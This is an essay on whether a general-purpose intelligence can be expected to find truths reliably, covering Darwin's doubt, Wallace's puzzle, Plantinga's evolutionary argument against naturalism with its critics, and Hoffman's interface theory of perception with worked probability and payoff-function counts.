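# Whether a general-purpose intelligence should be expected to find truths as reliably as it navigates its environment

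## The question and the argument from general intelligence

Natural selection spreads heritable traits whose bearers leave more surviving offspring. It shaped the human brain, like the rest of the body, in people who lived by hunting and gathering. The article *The brain's versatile toolbox* dates the brain's modern form and size to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, well before farming or writing, when people had no use for astrophysics. Yet people with much the same kind of brain have since worked out the theory of relativity, proved theorems about infinite sets and reconstructed the early history of the universe.

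Scholars disagree about whether a general-purpose intelligence should be expected to find truths as reliably as it navigates its environment. Some think it should, because a mind that can cope with new surroundings has to be able to find out how things are, and nothing confines that ability to matters of survival. Others reply that a creature can act well while believing many false things, that human reasoning may still have quirks from the conditions it evolved in, and that people often succeed with tools they do not understand. The answer affects how much we should trust human thinking about subjects far from daily life, such as cosmology, ethics or the foundations of mathematics.

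### Darwin's doubt and Wallace's puzzle

Darwin himself raised this worry in *To William Graham 3 July 1881*. He thanked Graham, a philosopher and political economist, for a book that had expressed his own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. But he had a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of the human mind, which developed from "the mind of the lower animals", are "at all trustworthy", and he asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

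Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, went through Darwin's letters and autobiography and concludes that Darwin distrusted only abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs, and beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. Out of context, Darwin's remark to Graham looks like a doubt about every human belief, and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga later quoted it in support of an argument with that scope. But in 1860 Darwin had told the botanist Asa Gray that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton as a human on whether God designed the world. In the autobiography, discussing a First Cause, he wondered about trusting the mind "when it draws such grand conclusions". A few weeks after the letter to Graham, he wrote to another correspondent that he had little faith in human "intuitions", because the mind had developed, "as I cannot doubt", from an animal's.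 He could hardly have written "as I cannot doubt" if he doubted all his beliefs, since evolution was one of them.

Graham was not persuaded by even the narrow version. In *From William Graham* (before 5 August 1881), he pointed out that the power of reasoning has the same animal origin, and that nobody distrusts it on that account. Why, then, distrust "the faculty which gives data"? He did allow that intuitions are weaker in one respect, because people can compare what they perceive through their five senses and reach a consensus about the facts, but cannot do this with intuitions. That seems a better reason to doubt intuitions than their animal origin. Philosophers now call reasoning like Darwin's a debunking argument, in which a belief loses its support because its cause had nothing to do with its truth.

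Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted the human mind's abilities but doubted that selection could have produced them. In his 1870 essay *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, he started from the premise that selection improves an organ only as far as its owner needs in the struggle for existence. He then compared skulls and put the brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilized man" in the ratio 10 : 26 : 32. He believed that a forager's life required little more thought than a gorilla's, so the forager's brain was "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor", an organ that "seems prepared in advance" for civilisation. Because selection cannot prepare an organ for future needs, Wallace inferred that some other power had guided human development.

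Most of Wallace's evidence is worthless, because he took brain volume as a measure of intellect, ranked living peoples by the racial assumptions of his day, and believed that foragers hardly reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the belief about foragers in *The cognitive niche* (2010), where he quotes an anthropologist's account of Yanomamö hunters in South America hunting an armadillo. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth, smoke it, watch where else smoke comes out, and seal those exits. Once, after they had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They dug where they heard it and reached the armadillo on the first try.

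Foragers needed a great deal of intelligence. The part of Wallace's puzzle that remains is why the intelligence they needed for tasks like hunting armadillos also works for calculus.

### What reliability means, and why the domain matters

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many subjects, including new ones. Navigation means acting successfully in one's surroundings, which includes finding food, avoiding danger and reaching goals. The ancestral environment is the set of conditions in which natural selection shaped the human mind. A domain is a class of problems or subject matter, such as the motion of objects, social exchange or ethics.

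The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, and this figure means little unless the domain is specified. Suppose a woman forms 1,000 beliefs in a day about where things are, 990 of them true, and ten about the origin of the universe, two of them true. Overall, about 98 percent of her beliefs are true (992 of 1,010), mainly because so many of them are about where things are. In cosmology, only 20 percent are true. A claim that evolution made human beliefs "mostly true" could therefore be correct overall and still give no support to any belief about cosmology.

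The reliability of human thinking differs greatly between domains. Pinker says that without schooling, people tend to hold a medieval theory of motion, believe that living kinds have fixed essences, and understand economics as barter and returned favours. Scientists have had to correct these intuitions one by one, though people who hold them handle spears, burrows and rivals well enough to survive.

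One source of the unevenness is the heuristic, a quick rule of judgment that works well enough in the conditions it is suited to. *Evolution and truth* (2011), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, gives the example of an animal that startles at any sudden noise or shadow. If it waited to be sure, a leopard could catch it. Startling helps the animal survive, but it is a bias, meaning a systematic error rather than a random one. If the animal has beliefs, it believes leopards are present far more often than they are. The post adds that selection only requires a trait to be good enough against the competition, and that a concept that has worked well in one domain is not guaranteed to work in another.

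### The argument in four steps

The argument from general intelligence is a reply to both Darwin and Wallace. On this argument, human success in mathematics and cosmology need not be luck, even if selection acted only on survival.

1. Our ancestors faced problems that were varied and often new.
2. Solving such problems favoured general procedures for modelling the surroundings and drawing inferences about them.
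3. Those procedures do not depend on subject matter.
4. So they carry over to truths that have no bearing on survival.

The best-known recent form of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI and use human evolution as their main example of how general intelligence can arise. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, while humans in metal vehicles outfly the falcon and outdive the whale. Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, but selection on the problems they did face made them good at "solving problems, broadly construed". Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* that humans landed on the Moon without first going through generations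 of selection against the worst rocket engineers.

These are feats of engineering, and extending the argument to truths without practical use is a further step. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *General intelligence* takes that step, arguing that the difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests a link between a species' ability to land probes on Mars and its ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody uses the theorem to navigate their environment, so this comes close to the conclusion in step 4. But the comparison is weak evidence, because it involves only two species and chimpanzees do neither of these things.

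**Varied and new problems.** There is good evidence for this premise. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago, and by about 10,000 years ago foragers lived in every land habitat except Antarctica and some remote islands, from hot deserts to arctic tundra. Pinker adds that human ancestors gained from reasoning out new ways to attack their prey, because animals and plants take many generations to evolve new defences, while a hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon. But each person may not have solved these problems by their own reasoning. An arctic family survives with parkas and kayaks that earlier generations improved, and copying a kayak takes less insight than inventing one.

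Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate general procedures with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can reach an address she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, and even lay out streets for another town. Beth has a world model, which is information in an agent that suffices to predict what follows from its actions. Her method takes more effort at the start and is worth it when destinations keep changing, so the case for step 2 is only as strong as the case for novelty in step 1.

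It is also unclear how such an ability could evolve, because selection acts on conditions that recur over generations, and a new problem is by definition one that has not recurred. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, takes this puzzle from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He answers that problems that look new involve abstract relations that have recurred. A snare, a pit and a fish weir are different objects, but whoever builds one relies on a present cause to bring about a later effect, and that relation existed in every generation. The rival view is that the mind is largely a collection of specialised mechanisms that each evolved for one domain, with much less general reasoning than is assumed in step 2.

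Soares and Pinker each explain how ways of thinking learned on one subject could work on others. Soares, writing about AI systems in training, argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because one simple logical structure underlies them, just as the same laws of arithmetic underlie every sum about bags of apples. Pinker describes a more modest mechanism, in which people take the faculties they evolved for space and force and apply them to other subjects by analogy. For example, if an object moves from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not there before, and the same inference applies to ownership when Michael gives something to Lisa, who now owns it and did not before. Position in space behaves like the value of a variable and pushing behaves like causing, and Pinker suggests that these two notions give a mind the basic elements of scientific thinking.

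If Soares is right, accurate thinking is a single ability that a mind can apply to any subject. On Pinker's account, reasoning transfers to a new subject when that subject has the same structure as the old one. Someone who borrows a structure that doesn't fit can reason without error and still reach a false conclusion.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion also depends on the data people reason from. Valid inference preserves truth but does not supply it, so a general procedure has to start from data, which brings back Graham's question about the faculty that provides them. The data for building a rocket are measurements, but the data on whether God exists or lying is wrong may be largely intuitions, which skill at inference does not improve. The argument therefore supports the claim that people can find truths that have little to do with survival when they have suitable data.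 It does not by itself show that they will be as reliable about those truths as they are about armadillos.

### How general is human intelligence?

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that human intelligence is not universal, that the best chess programs play at a level no unaided human can reach, that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. The entry *General intelligence* concedes that humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively a much easier problem. It adds that programmers rely on a visual system that evolved for evading tigers, which is one reason they program so badly. Soares remarks that humans "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense". These concessions matter because a mind that falls short of lawful reasoning could carry its old biases into every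 new subject along with its skills.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go much further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, maintaining that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks of survival in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. By this reasoning, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program is far better. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of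 all possible problems.

Much of this exchange is about how many problems a mind can solve, not how many of its beliefs are true. Carlsen misses winning moves that a computer finds, yet most of what he believes about chess is true. A mind could know almost nothing and still be highly reliable about the few things it has opinions on. The remark about blind spots is a more serious problem for the four-step argument. People discovered how weak humans are at chess because someone built a machine that beats them. In a domain with no such opponent, people might be just as weak and have no way of noticing.

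Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them. The article is about AI, but the distinction also matters for human knowledge. If people can also steer well without understanding, then successful steering, including reaching the Moon, is weaker evidence of true belief than it seems.

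### Three questions

Three questions therefore decide how far the argument reaches in any particular case.

The animal that startles at shadows suggests that successful action does not always require accurate representation. A representation is veridical if it preserves the actual structure of the thing it represents. The argument works only if at least some of the representations behind successful action are veridical, because otherwise there is no ability to find truths that could transfer to other domains.

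A mind might be accurate about burrows and prey because it has general procedures, or because it has good specialised mechanisms for burrows and prey. Its performance on familiar problems will look much the same either way, so evidence about whether its reliability carries over to new domains has to come from unfamiliar problems.

Where reliability does not carry over, whether people can detect their errors depends on feedback, meaning consequences or checks that show a belief to be wrong. An engineer with a mistaken belief about fuel may lose a rocket and go looking for the mistake. Darwin's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance would have led to no such failure, even if it was false.

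## Plantinga's tiger and whether useful action needs true belief

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who runs away from a hungry tiger. The obvious explanation is that Paul believes the tiger will eat him and wants to live, but Plantinga offers several others. Perhaps Paul would like to be eaten by a tiger, but thinks this one is unlikely to do it and runs off to find another. Perhaps he thinks the tiger is a friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or perhaps he thinks the tiger is a recurring illusion, and has decided to run a mile whenever he sees it to keep his weight down. In each case, Paul has false beliefs about the tiger but still survives.

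The stories are silly, but they illustrate that a false belief can lead to the right action if the right desire goes with it, since actions come from beliefs and desires together. Natural selection affects animals' beliefs only through what the animals do. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body where it has to be for feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." If so, the argument from general intelligence has no basis, because people who hunt armadillos successfully might have hardly any true beliefs about armadillos, and so no ability to find truths that they could apply to other subjects.

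### An argument against naturalism

Plantinga argues against naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He does not object to evolution itself, and thinks God may have guided it so that people would be capable of knowledge. He writes N for naturalism, E for the claim that human minds evolved in the way current theory describes, and R for the claim that human faculties such as perception, memory and reasoning are reliable, meaning that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. P(R/N&E) is the probability of R given both N and E. The argument has four steps.

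1. P(R/N&E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. So anyone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a reason to stop believing R.
3. Anyone with a reason to stop believing R has a reason to doubt everything that their faculties have led them to believe.
4. N and E are among those beliefs, so accepting them together is self-defeating.

In support of step 2, Plantinga imagines someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable. The buyer cannot say how likely the thermometer is to work, but would be unwise to trust it. A naturalist could not establish that her faculties are reliable by having scientists test them, because she would need the same faculties to read the results. Cross stresses in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism* that this would not show that naturalism is false. The conclusion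 is that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both naturalism and evolution, even if both are true.

Most of the controversy is about step 1. Plantinga imagines a population of creatures much like us and asks how their beliefs are related to their behaviour. One possibility is that the content of a belief, meaning what the creature believes, has no effect on what it does. Nearly all naturalists think that a belief is a structure of neurons, and the physical properties of the neurons might do all the causing. He puts the probability of this at 0.7, and the probability that the creatures would then be reliable at 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, which gets the remaining 0.3, he puts the probability of reliability at 0.9. The weighted average is:

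P(R/N&E) = (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41

Plantinga says that such numbers can only be vague estimates, but they show that the tiger example has little effect on the result. Paul's odd desires are a reason to write 0.9 instead of 1, and using 1 would raise the result only to 0.44. The result is low because of the 0.7, which reflects a disputed theory about how minds work. In a note, Plantinga considers treating the two possibilities as equally likely, which raises the result to 0.55 and makes reliability more probable than not.

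### A thousand beliefs at even odds

A naturalist can object that having a certain content simply is having certain physical properties, in which case content affects behaviour whenever those properties do. Plantinga answers with a second calculation. The physical properties would cause the same behaviour whether the content was true or false, he argues, so the chance that any given belief is true is about one half. Suppose that a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and that reliability requires at least three quarters of them to be true. The probability of this equals the probability of at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin:

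Σ (from k = 750 to 1,000) C(1,000, k) / 2^1,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

Here C(1,000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k beliefs are true. Plantinga correctly gives the probability as less than 10⁻⁵⁸. For a single faculty that produces 100 beliefs, he gives an upper limit of 0.000001, and the exact figure is lower, about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

Almost all of this improbability comes from assuming that the beliefs are independent, like coin tosses. A creature's beliefs come from a handful of faculties, and a person with good eyesight will be right about thousands of things for the same reason. If the 1,000 beliefs fall into equal groups, and the beliefs in each group are either all true or all false with even odds, each belief still has one chance in two of being true, but the improbability is much smaller.

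| Independent groups | Beliefs in each group | Probability that at least three quarters of all beliefs are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 100 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Even odds that a belief is true would still trouble a naturalist, so the figure of one half matters too. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that choosing this figure assumes what the calculation was supposed to prove. Suppose a tiger is present half of the times Paul looks around. If he forms the belief that there is a tiger 95 percent of the time when there is one and 5 percent of the time when there isn't, that belief is true 95 percent of the times he forms it. For it to be true only half of those times, he would have to form it just as often without a tiger as with one, and a mechanism that does this is unreliable by definition.

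The charge is a little harsh, because Plantinga does give a reason for the figure, which is that truth makes no difference to what a belief causes. But Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, explain why this reason is not enough. Once we know that a storm is coming, a barometer reading makes no difference to the chance of rain. Rain is still more likely when the barometer is low, because low readings and storms go together. Similarly, once we know that some beliefs produce adaptive behaviour, their truth may make no further difference to whether they evolve. True beliefs could still be more likely to evolve than false ones, if they produce adaptive behaviour more often.

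### The case for evolved reliability

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reconstruct the opposing argument in nine steps.

1. Organisms have to interact with their environment to survive and reproduce.
2. An organism's beliefs guide this interaction.
3. So there is a correlation between an organism's beliefs and its fitness, meaning its likelihood of surviving and reproducing.
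4. True beliefs are, overall, better guides to action than false ones. **(Plantinga's main target)**
5. Beliefs have a basis in the nervous system.
6. So natural selection will weed out neural structures that give rise to false beliefs.
7. Natural selection is the main driving force of evolution.
8. So evolution will produce organisms whose cognitive systems produce true beliefs overall.
9. So belief in evolution and naturalism is justified.

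Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolution produces some false beliefs, because heuristics can give up some accuracy for speed, and mechanisms that worked in the ancestral environment can mislead people in a modern one. Step 4 is a claim about what happens overall, so a story about one man and one tiger cannot refute it. Plantinga can block the step only if false beliefs are generally about as useful as true ones.

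Plantinga sometimes argues that survival does not require belief at all. Many simple organisms manage with what he calls indicators, internal states that vary with something outside, such as the presence of a predator, and trigger a response. Bacteria do very well without beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick reply that what an organism needs depends on how its ancestors evolved. Most organisms live without wings, but a bird still needs good ones. Similarly, once a lineage has evolved to guide its actions by beliefs, false ones will do harm.

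The philosopher Evan Fales argues that the machinery for forming beliefs uses energy, so it is unlikely to have evolved unless it affected behaviour. Boudry and Vlerick take up this argument. It gives good reason to think that the neural structures behind beliefs affect behaviour, but weaker reason to think that the beliefs are true, because Plantinga already accepts that the structures affect behaviour. He doubts that the content of the beliefs plays any part in this.

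### Could a belief have any content at all?

According to Cross, Plantinga's recent versions of the argument leave out the stories about Paul and rely on this doubt about content instead. Suppose an animal's brain state occurs whenever a tiger is near and makes the animal flee. The state may also be a belief, but on Plantinga's view its role in tracking tigers does not settle the belief's content. Cross considers an extreme case in which the state that tracks predators is the belief that there are no predators nearby. Such an animal would do best when its beliefs were false. If all possible contents are equally likely, a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true.

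Boudry and Vlerick object that this treats content as a label that one could stick on any neural structure. They compare it to switching the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator. The key now labeled "4" still enters a 3. It is the 3 key because of how it connects to the rest of the machine. Similarly, a state that never leads a person who fears snakebites to avoid a snake is not the belief that the snake is dangerous.

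Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief*, develops the idea with a thirsty man who will die unless he walks five miles south to the only water he can reach. A brain state, combined with his thirst, makes him walk south. That state is much more likely to be the belief that there is water to the south than the belief that there is water to the north. So if he walks south he survives, probably with a true belief, and if he walks north he dies, probably with a false one. Law thinks each piece of behaviour counts for some belief contents and against others, though no single piece fixes the content. He also points out that the content need not cause anything. As long as certain contents go with certain behaviour, selection for the behaviour also selects for the contents.

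This helps to answer the coin-toss argument. A man who believes a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not he is right, so Plantinga is correct that the truth of the belief makes no difference to his behaviour. But it makes a great difference to whether he survives, and Boudry and Vlerick argue that Plantinga confuses the effect on behaviour with the effect on survival.

Miller (2014), in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, defends Plantinga. He argues that Law has shown at most that people would be reliable if content and behaviour fitted together in the right way, and that Law must also show that this fit is probable if naturalism is true. Similarly, a lawyer whose client was filmed at a robbery cannot clear him just by saying that an identical twin would explain the footage, without some reason to believe the twin exists. Miller thinks that constraints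 favouring true beliefs are no more likely than constraints favouring false ones, so if constraints of some kind exist, the probability that they favour true beliefs is at most 0.5. He also puts the probability that any exist below 0.5, so the probability of the kind Law needs is at most 0.25.

The two kinds of constraint do not seem to be on a par. If content usually ran contrary to successful behaviour, the best guess about a thirsty man who walks to a spring would be that he believes there is no water there, and our ordinary way of working out what people believe would fail everywhere. Cross suggests a more general answer on Law's behalf. If the concept of belief includes a fit between a belief's content and what people do, that fit holds whether or not naturalism is true, and it is not an extra hypothesis that needs its own probability. Miller is right, though, that a loose fit would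 not be enough, because it could make true beliefs a little more likely and still leave most beliefs false.

Cross does not expect the dispute to end soon, because it depends on unsettled questions about how a physical thing can have content at all. But both sides agree that true beliefs are in fact adaptive, which is the point that matters most for general intelligence. Cross quotes Plantinga as saying that a gazelle that took lions for friendly house cats would not live long. Plantinga denies that true beliefs would be any more adaptive than false ones if materialism were true.

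### One false belief and three goals

Plantinga's stories about Paul look plausible partly because each is about a single encounter. People use the same belief for many purposes and combine it with others to draw new conclusions, which makes it much harder for a false belief to keep leading to useful action.

Suppose Paul believes that the way to get close to a creature is to run away from it. He wants to get close to tigers, so when one appears, he runs away and survives.

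Later he is hungry. He knows that deer are good to eat and that he has to get close to one to spear it. Given his belief about running, he concludes that he should run away from the deer, and he gets no meat. Then his small daughter wanders off towards the river. He wants to reach her, so he runs away from her.

Giving Paul different desires would fix some of his actions but spoil others. If he wanted to keep away from deer, he would walk towards them, because he thinks that running away would bring him closer. But if he got within range and somehow killed one, he would have to carry the meat home. He correctly believes that carrying a carcass would keep him close to it, and he wants to keep away from deer, so he would leave it where it fell. Similarly, a wish to get away from his daughter would bring him to her side, but he would not pick her up. A man who believes that he can get close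 to creatures by walking towards them needs only ordinary desires, such as avoiding tigers, eating, and keeping his daughter safe.

*A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (Lemos 2003) quotes a passage in which Fales makes the same point with a caveman called Freddy. Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he thinks is light and soft. He also thinks that light, soft things kill snakes, so he drops the rock on an adder and survives. Then he meets an angry warthog. He still thinks the rock is light, and he believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he dances on it in the warthog's path as it charges.

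Law, in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, gives the general reason why such beliefs fail. Selection could in principle match a desire to a fixed false belief, but it cannot match desires in advance to all the conclusions that a bad method of reasoning will produce in new situations. A desire that makes one false conclusion harmless may make the next one deadly. Similarly, if a faulty memory reverses a man's true beliefs overnight, the desires that suited his beliefs in the evening will not suit his new beliefs in the morning. This supports the argument from general intelligence, because the more varied and unfamiliar an animal's problems are, the less it can rely on a stock of false beliefs with matching desires.

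Plantinga answers that some false beliefs are systematic and cause no such trouble. Perhaps Paul thinks that all the plants and animals around him are witches. In another version, which Lemos quotes, a tribe believes that God created everything, and its members can refer to things only in phrases like "the tiger creature". If there is no God, nothing is a creature in this sense, and all their beliefs about creatures are false. Yet believing that an approaching tiger creature is dangerous leads them to do the right thing every time, and they can combine this belief with their others without coming to harm.

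Beliefs like these would survive recombination, but it is doubtful that they evolved. Fitelson and Sober point out that selection acts only on variants that occur. Machine guns would help zebras against lions, but zebras didn't evolve them because no ancestral zebra had one. Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that systems of witch beliefs were available to our ancestors. Lemos thinks early humans had simpler beliefs, such as "that's dangerous" or "that's food", which involve no theory about what a tiger ultimately is.

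The tribe is also a strange example of people who get everything wrong, because its members know where the tigers are and which trees bear fruit, and they could draw an accurate map of their valley. Each of their beliefs about these things is false as a whole, but the error lies in a part that no action depends on, and everything that matters for action is accurate. Paul could have noticed that running from a tiger never let him pet it, but the tribe's members will never experience anything that shows them they are wrong.

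### From tigers to remote subjects

If people act on a belief in many different ways and freely combine it with others, it is unlikely to keep working unless it is at least roughly true in the respects that matter for those actions. This applies to many everyday beliefs about objects, places, animals and other people, but it does not make people highly reliable in every practical domain. Lemos describes birds that take every noise except birdsong as a sign of danger and get by despite many false alarms. He argues that if early humans had behaved this way, those who recognised danger more accurately would have got more food while the others were running away, so selection would have tended to reduce the errors. But it would have done so only as long as the extra food was worth any extra risk of missing a predator.

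Fitelson and Sober therefore want to replace R with a separate reliability figure for each subject. They would not be surprised, on evolutionary grounds, if people were very good at practical matters that affect survival and less gifted at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They also find gaps in the later steps of Plantinga's argument. Someone who gives up the claim that at least 90 percent of her beliefs are true can still believe that at least half of them are. Even if P(R/N&E) is low, she may have other grounds for R, just as someone who draws the seven of diamonds need not conclude that the deck was faulty just because the odds against that card were 51 to 1.

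Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, conceded an error in a preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had also criticised, but maintained that the main argument was unaffected. He can still say that any other grounds for R, the claim that our cognitive faculties are reliable, depend on the faculties that are in doubt. Fitelson and Sober accept that nobody can answer a doubt about all human faculties at once, but point out that this includes theists, who have to rely on their own reasoning to conclude that God made it reliable.

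A doubt limited to subjects remote from survival is harder to dismiss. Plantinga remarks that even if the need to survive made true beliefs likely in matters connected with survival, this would not extend to philosophy or to highly abstract science and mathematics, since hardly anyone has to prove Gödel's theorems in order to survive and reproduce. A forager's belief about the origin of the universe, like the tribe's belief that God made the tiger, could be wrong in many ways without affecting whether he eats. The usefulness of his everyday beliefs is therefore no evidence that this belief is true. The replies to Plantinga leave room for a narrower doubt, like Darwin's, about metaphysical beliefs.

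The method of reasoning might carry over. Law argues that selection favours sound ways of drawing conclusions, because unsound ones go wrong in new situations. Lemos thinks that science and mathematics extend the basic principles of inference our ancestors used to find food and avoid danger, and that it is therefore reasonable to regard them as reliable. Fitelson and Sober are more cautious. They accept that inferring B from "A" and "if A, then B" may work as well in quantum physics as in avoiding tigers, but a mental device that is reliable where it evolved can be highly unreliable in a new environment. Boudry and Vlerick add that science can correct many of the errors of unaided minds. But sound inference from a false belief can also produce more false beliefs. If the tribe reasons flawlessly from its belief that God made the tiger, it will reach a whole theology, and its hunters will be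 no worse off if that theology is false.

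## Simulated foragers and whether many goals favour accurate perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, questions what most participants in the dispute over Plantinga's argument assume, that Paul at least sees the tiger roughly as it is. According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, natural selection shaped our senses only to guide useful action, and the things we see, hear and touch are probably nothing like the world behind them.

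Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two documents in the same folder on the screen may sit far apart on the hard drive, and showing their real locations would only hinder the user. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash et al., 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, argues that space and time are our desktop and physical objects are icons on it. If so, the hunters who listened for a knotted vine had no accurate picture of armadillos, burrows or even distances, and the argument from general intelligence loses its starting premise.

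### A resource that is best in medium amounts

Order is one of the simplest structures that a veridical perception can preserve. Hearing, for example, preserves order if sounds with greater air pressure always seem louder. Prakash and colleagues argue that selection will rarely favour perceptions like this, because more of something is often no better for an animal. Both too little and too much oxygen kill people, and the same is true of blood sugar.

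*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a payoff function, which assigns each state of the world points towards survival and reproduction. A resource comes in amounts from 1 to 11, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Suppose a forager sees every amount as either red or green.

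| Perception | Amounts that look red | Amounts that look green | Average payoff of red | Average payoff of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves order | 1–6 | 7–11 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Tuned to payoff | 1–3 and 9–11 | 4–8 | 4 | 17.6 |

A forager whose perception preserves the order of amounts does best by eating what looks red, which earns an average of 11 points. A forager whose perception is tuned to payoff eats what looks green and averages 17.6, although it cannot tell too little from too much. If payoffs rose steadily with the amount, the order-preserving forager would do better.

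Hoffman's article *The Interface Theory of Perception* describes computer simulations of this kind of competition, in which accurate perceptions were never fitter than inaccurate ones of equal complexity and went extinct. The condition of equal complexity matters because a forager that could tell all 11 amounts apart would take amount 6 whenever it was on offer and get 20 points. Accurate perception loses in the example because two colours are too few to show both the order of the amounts and their value.

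*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) contains a more general theorem that a strategy of maximising expected payoff does consistently better than one that tries to estimate the true state of the world. Suppose an animal hears a sudden noise, and such noises come from the wind four times out of five and from a leopard once. If the animal acted on the most likely cause, it would stay put, whereas if it took the payoffs into account, it would run. But an animal that runs for this reason need not be wrong about anything. To calculate its expected payoff, it would have to know how likely wind and leopards are, and it does better because it allows for its uncertainty. Selection could also build in the habit of running without any calculation, but then we could learn little from the animal's success about how it represents the world.

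Hoffman does not claim that we perceive fitness accurately either. In a reply to a critic in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he says perceptions only have to be good enough to collect more fitness points than competitors do.

### Counting payoff functions

On this account, whether selection favours order-preserving perception depends on whether the payoff function preserves order. Prakash and colleagues therefore count how many payoff functions do. With n states of the world and m possible payoffs, there are m^n functions, since each state can have any of the m payoffs. They exclude the (m − 1)^n functions that never reach the highest payoff, because no strategy could earn that payoff, and call the remaining m^n − (m − 1)^n functions admissible.

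A payoff function preserves order if payoffs never fall as the amount goes up, or never rise. A function that never falls has to give the largest amount the highest payoff. The other n − 1 payoffs form a sequence that never falls, and there are C(n + m − 2, m − 1) such sequences. There are as many functions that never rise, so the total is 2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1).

| States and payoffs | Admissible functions | Functions that preserve order | Share |
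|---|---|---|---|
| n = m = 4 | 4⁴ − 3⁴ = 175 | 2 × C(6, 3) = 40 | 22.9% |
| n = m = 10 | 10¹⁰ − 9¹⁰ = 6,513,215,599 | 2 × C(18, 9) = 97,240 | 0.0015% |

The formula counts one function twice, because a function that gives every state the highest payoff neither falls nor rises. The exact numbers are 39 and 97,239, but the share still goes to zero as the number of states grows. Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for three other structures, involving symmetry, rotation and probability. They conclude that the probability of perceiving any of the four accurately is zero.

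The theorem about rotation is less impressive than it sounds, because there was never much reason to expect payoffs to form a circle, with the highest next to the lowest. A payoff function preserves a cyclic structure, like that of the hours on a clock, only if the payoffs are arranged this way. When n = m = 10, only ten functions qualify.

All the counts also give every payoff function equal weight. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the standard unbiased choice. They argue that anyone who prefers another weighting has to explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can.

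But weighting all payoff functions equally amounts to drawing each state's payoff separately at random, so it is less neutral than it looks. A pool with five units of salt might then be ideal, one with six deadly and one with seven ideal again. When n = m = 10, only 4,686,825 of the admissible functions, about one in 1,400, have no such dips. These include the payoff functions for oxygen and blood sugar, which rise to a peak and then fall. Physics and chemistry give a reason to weight such functions more heavily, since similar amounts of a substance usually have similar effects on a body. Berke and colleagues add that an animal would gain nothing by perceiving the order of the amounts if payoffs were unrelated to that order.

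But a better weighting is not enough to make selection generally favour accurate perception, because even among the 4,686,825 functions without dips, only about 2 percent preserve order. Hoffman has a good case that, as long as an animal has a single payoff function, selection will often favour perception that scrambles the order of things.

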